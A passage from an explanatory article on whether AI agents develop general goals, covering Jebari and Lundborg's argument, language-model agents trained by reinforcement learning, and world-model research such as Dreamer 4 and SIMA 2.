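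The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a program that earns points when its character rescues sheep in a maze. A wolf can kill the character, so the program learns to keep it alive. Jebari and Lundborg object that the program has only learned which sequence of moves scores well, and would not avoid a different predator. An experiment could settle this for any particular program. MuZero-style programs score poorly in unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, which gives the objection some support, but training on a wider range of mazes and predators might produce more general caution.

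The second step of their argument has a deeper problem. They allow that an outside influence can create new desires, and training, which is also called learning, is arguably such an influence because it changes a network's weights according to a reward that people chose. The argument therefore works best for a finished program that gathers facts while its aims stay fixed. It does not rule out that training a network on many kinds of tasks could give it broader aims than any single task required.

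### How people build general agents in 2026

The most general agents in 2026 come from a different line of research. Developers start with a language model, which learns to predict text written by people. They then train it by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be scored, such as writing code that passes tests, and connect it to tools such as a web browser. The agent writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and continues.

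Such an agent receives its goal in words, so a user can give it a new one without retraining. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, a tendency to do whatever the user asks is an extremely productive desire. As their argument would predict, people trained this tendency into language models on purpose, and it did not emerge from a chess program. Jebari and Lundborg had hoped that this need for deliberate work would make it realistic to limit the creation of general agents, but companies now sell them widely.

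Tree search plays a much smaller part in agents built on language models than in AlphaZero. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried MCTS while developing its R1 model and reported in 2025 that it could not make the method work at scale. At each step, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, far more options than a chess engine has. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a value network to judge unfinished answers. Language models can still consider alternatives by writing them down, abandoning a failed approach or making several attempts, but they do this without a hand-written program that keeps a tree of positions and counts visits to each one.

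Whether these agents use a world model depends on the definition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for video generators, learned simulators and models that predict what will happen after an action, and that even a policy can be seen as containing an implicit model. The theorem from Richens and colleagues concerns this implicit sense. It gives a reason to expect that any language-model agent that succeeds at varied long tasks contains some model of the world, but not that programmers can search that model as they do MuZero's.

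Other researchers train separate world models. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings and then practised inside its own predictions. It could obtain diamonds, which takes a long series of steps, without practising in the real game. Unlike MuZero, it learned to predict what the screen would show and used its model for practice instead of searching a tree before each action.

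Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, combines the two approaches. It uses the language model Gemini to follow instructions in three-dimensional games, and it can also act in worlds generated by Genie 3, a separate world model. To let SIMA 2 improve without more human examples, its developers had Gemini suggest practice tasks and score the attempts.

Silver left Google DeepMind in early 2026 for a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build systems that discover knowledge through their own experience instead of taking it from human text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs to develop world models that predict abstract descriptions of what will happen, leaving out unpredictable details. MuZero's hidden states also leave out detail, but what they need to keep depends on the reward. LeCun's models learn mainly from observation, before anyone specifies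 a task, so the same model could in principle serve many goals.

These systems still need someone or something to supply their goals. Dreamer 4's developers chose which Minecraft tasks to reward, and SIMA 2 gets its tasks from users or from Gemini. Oh lists a system's ability to form its own goals and to plan over long periods among the main unsolved problems on the way to general intelligence.
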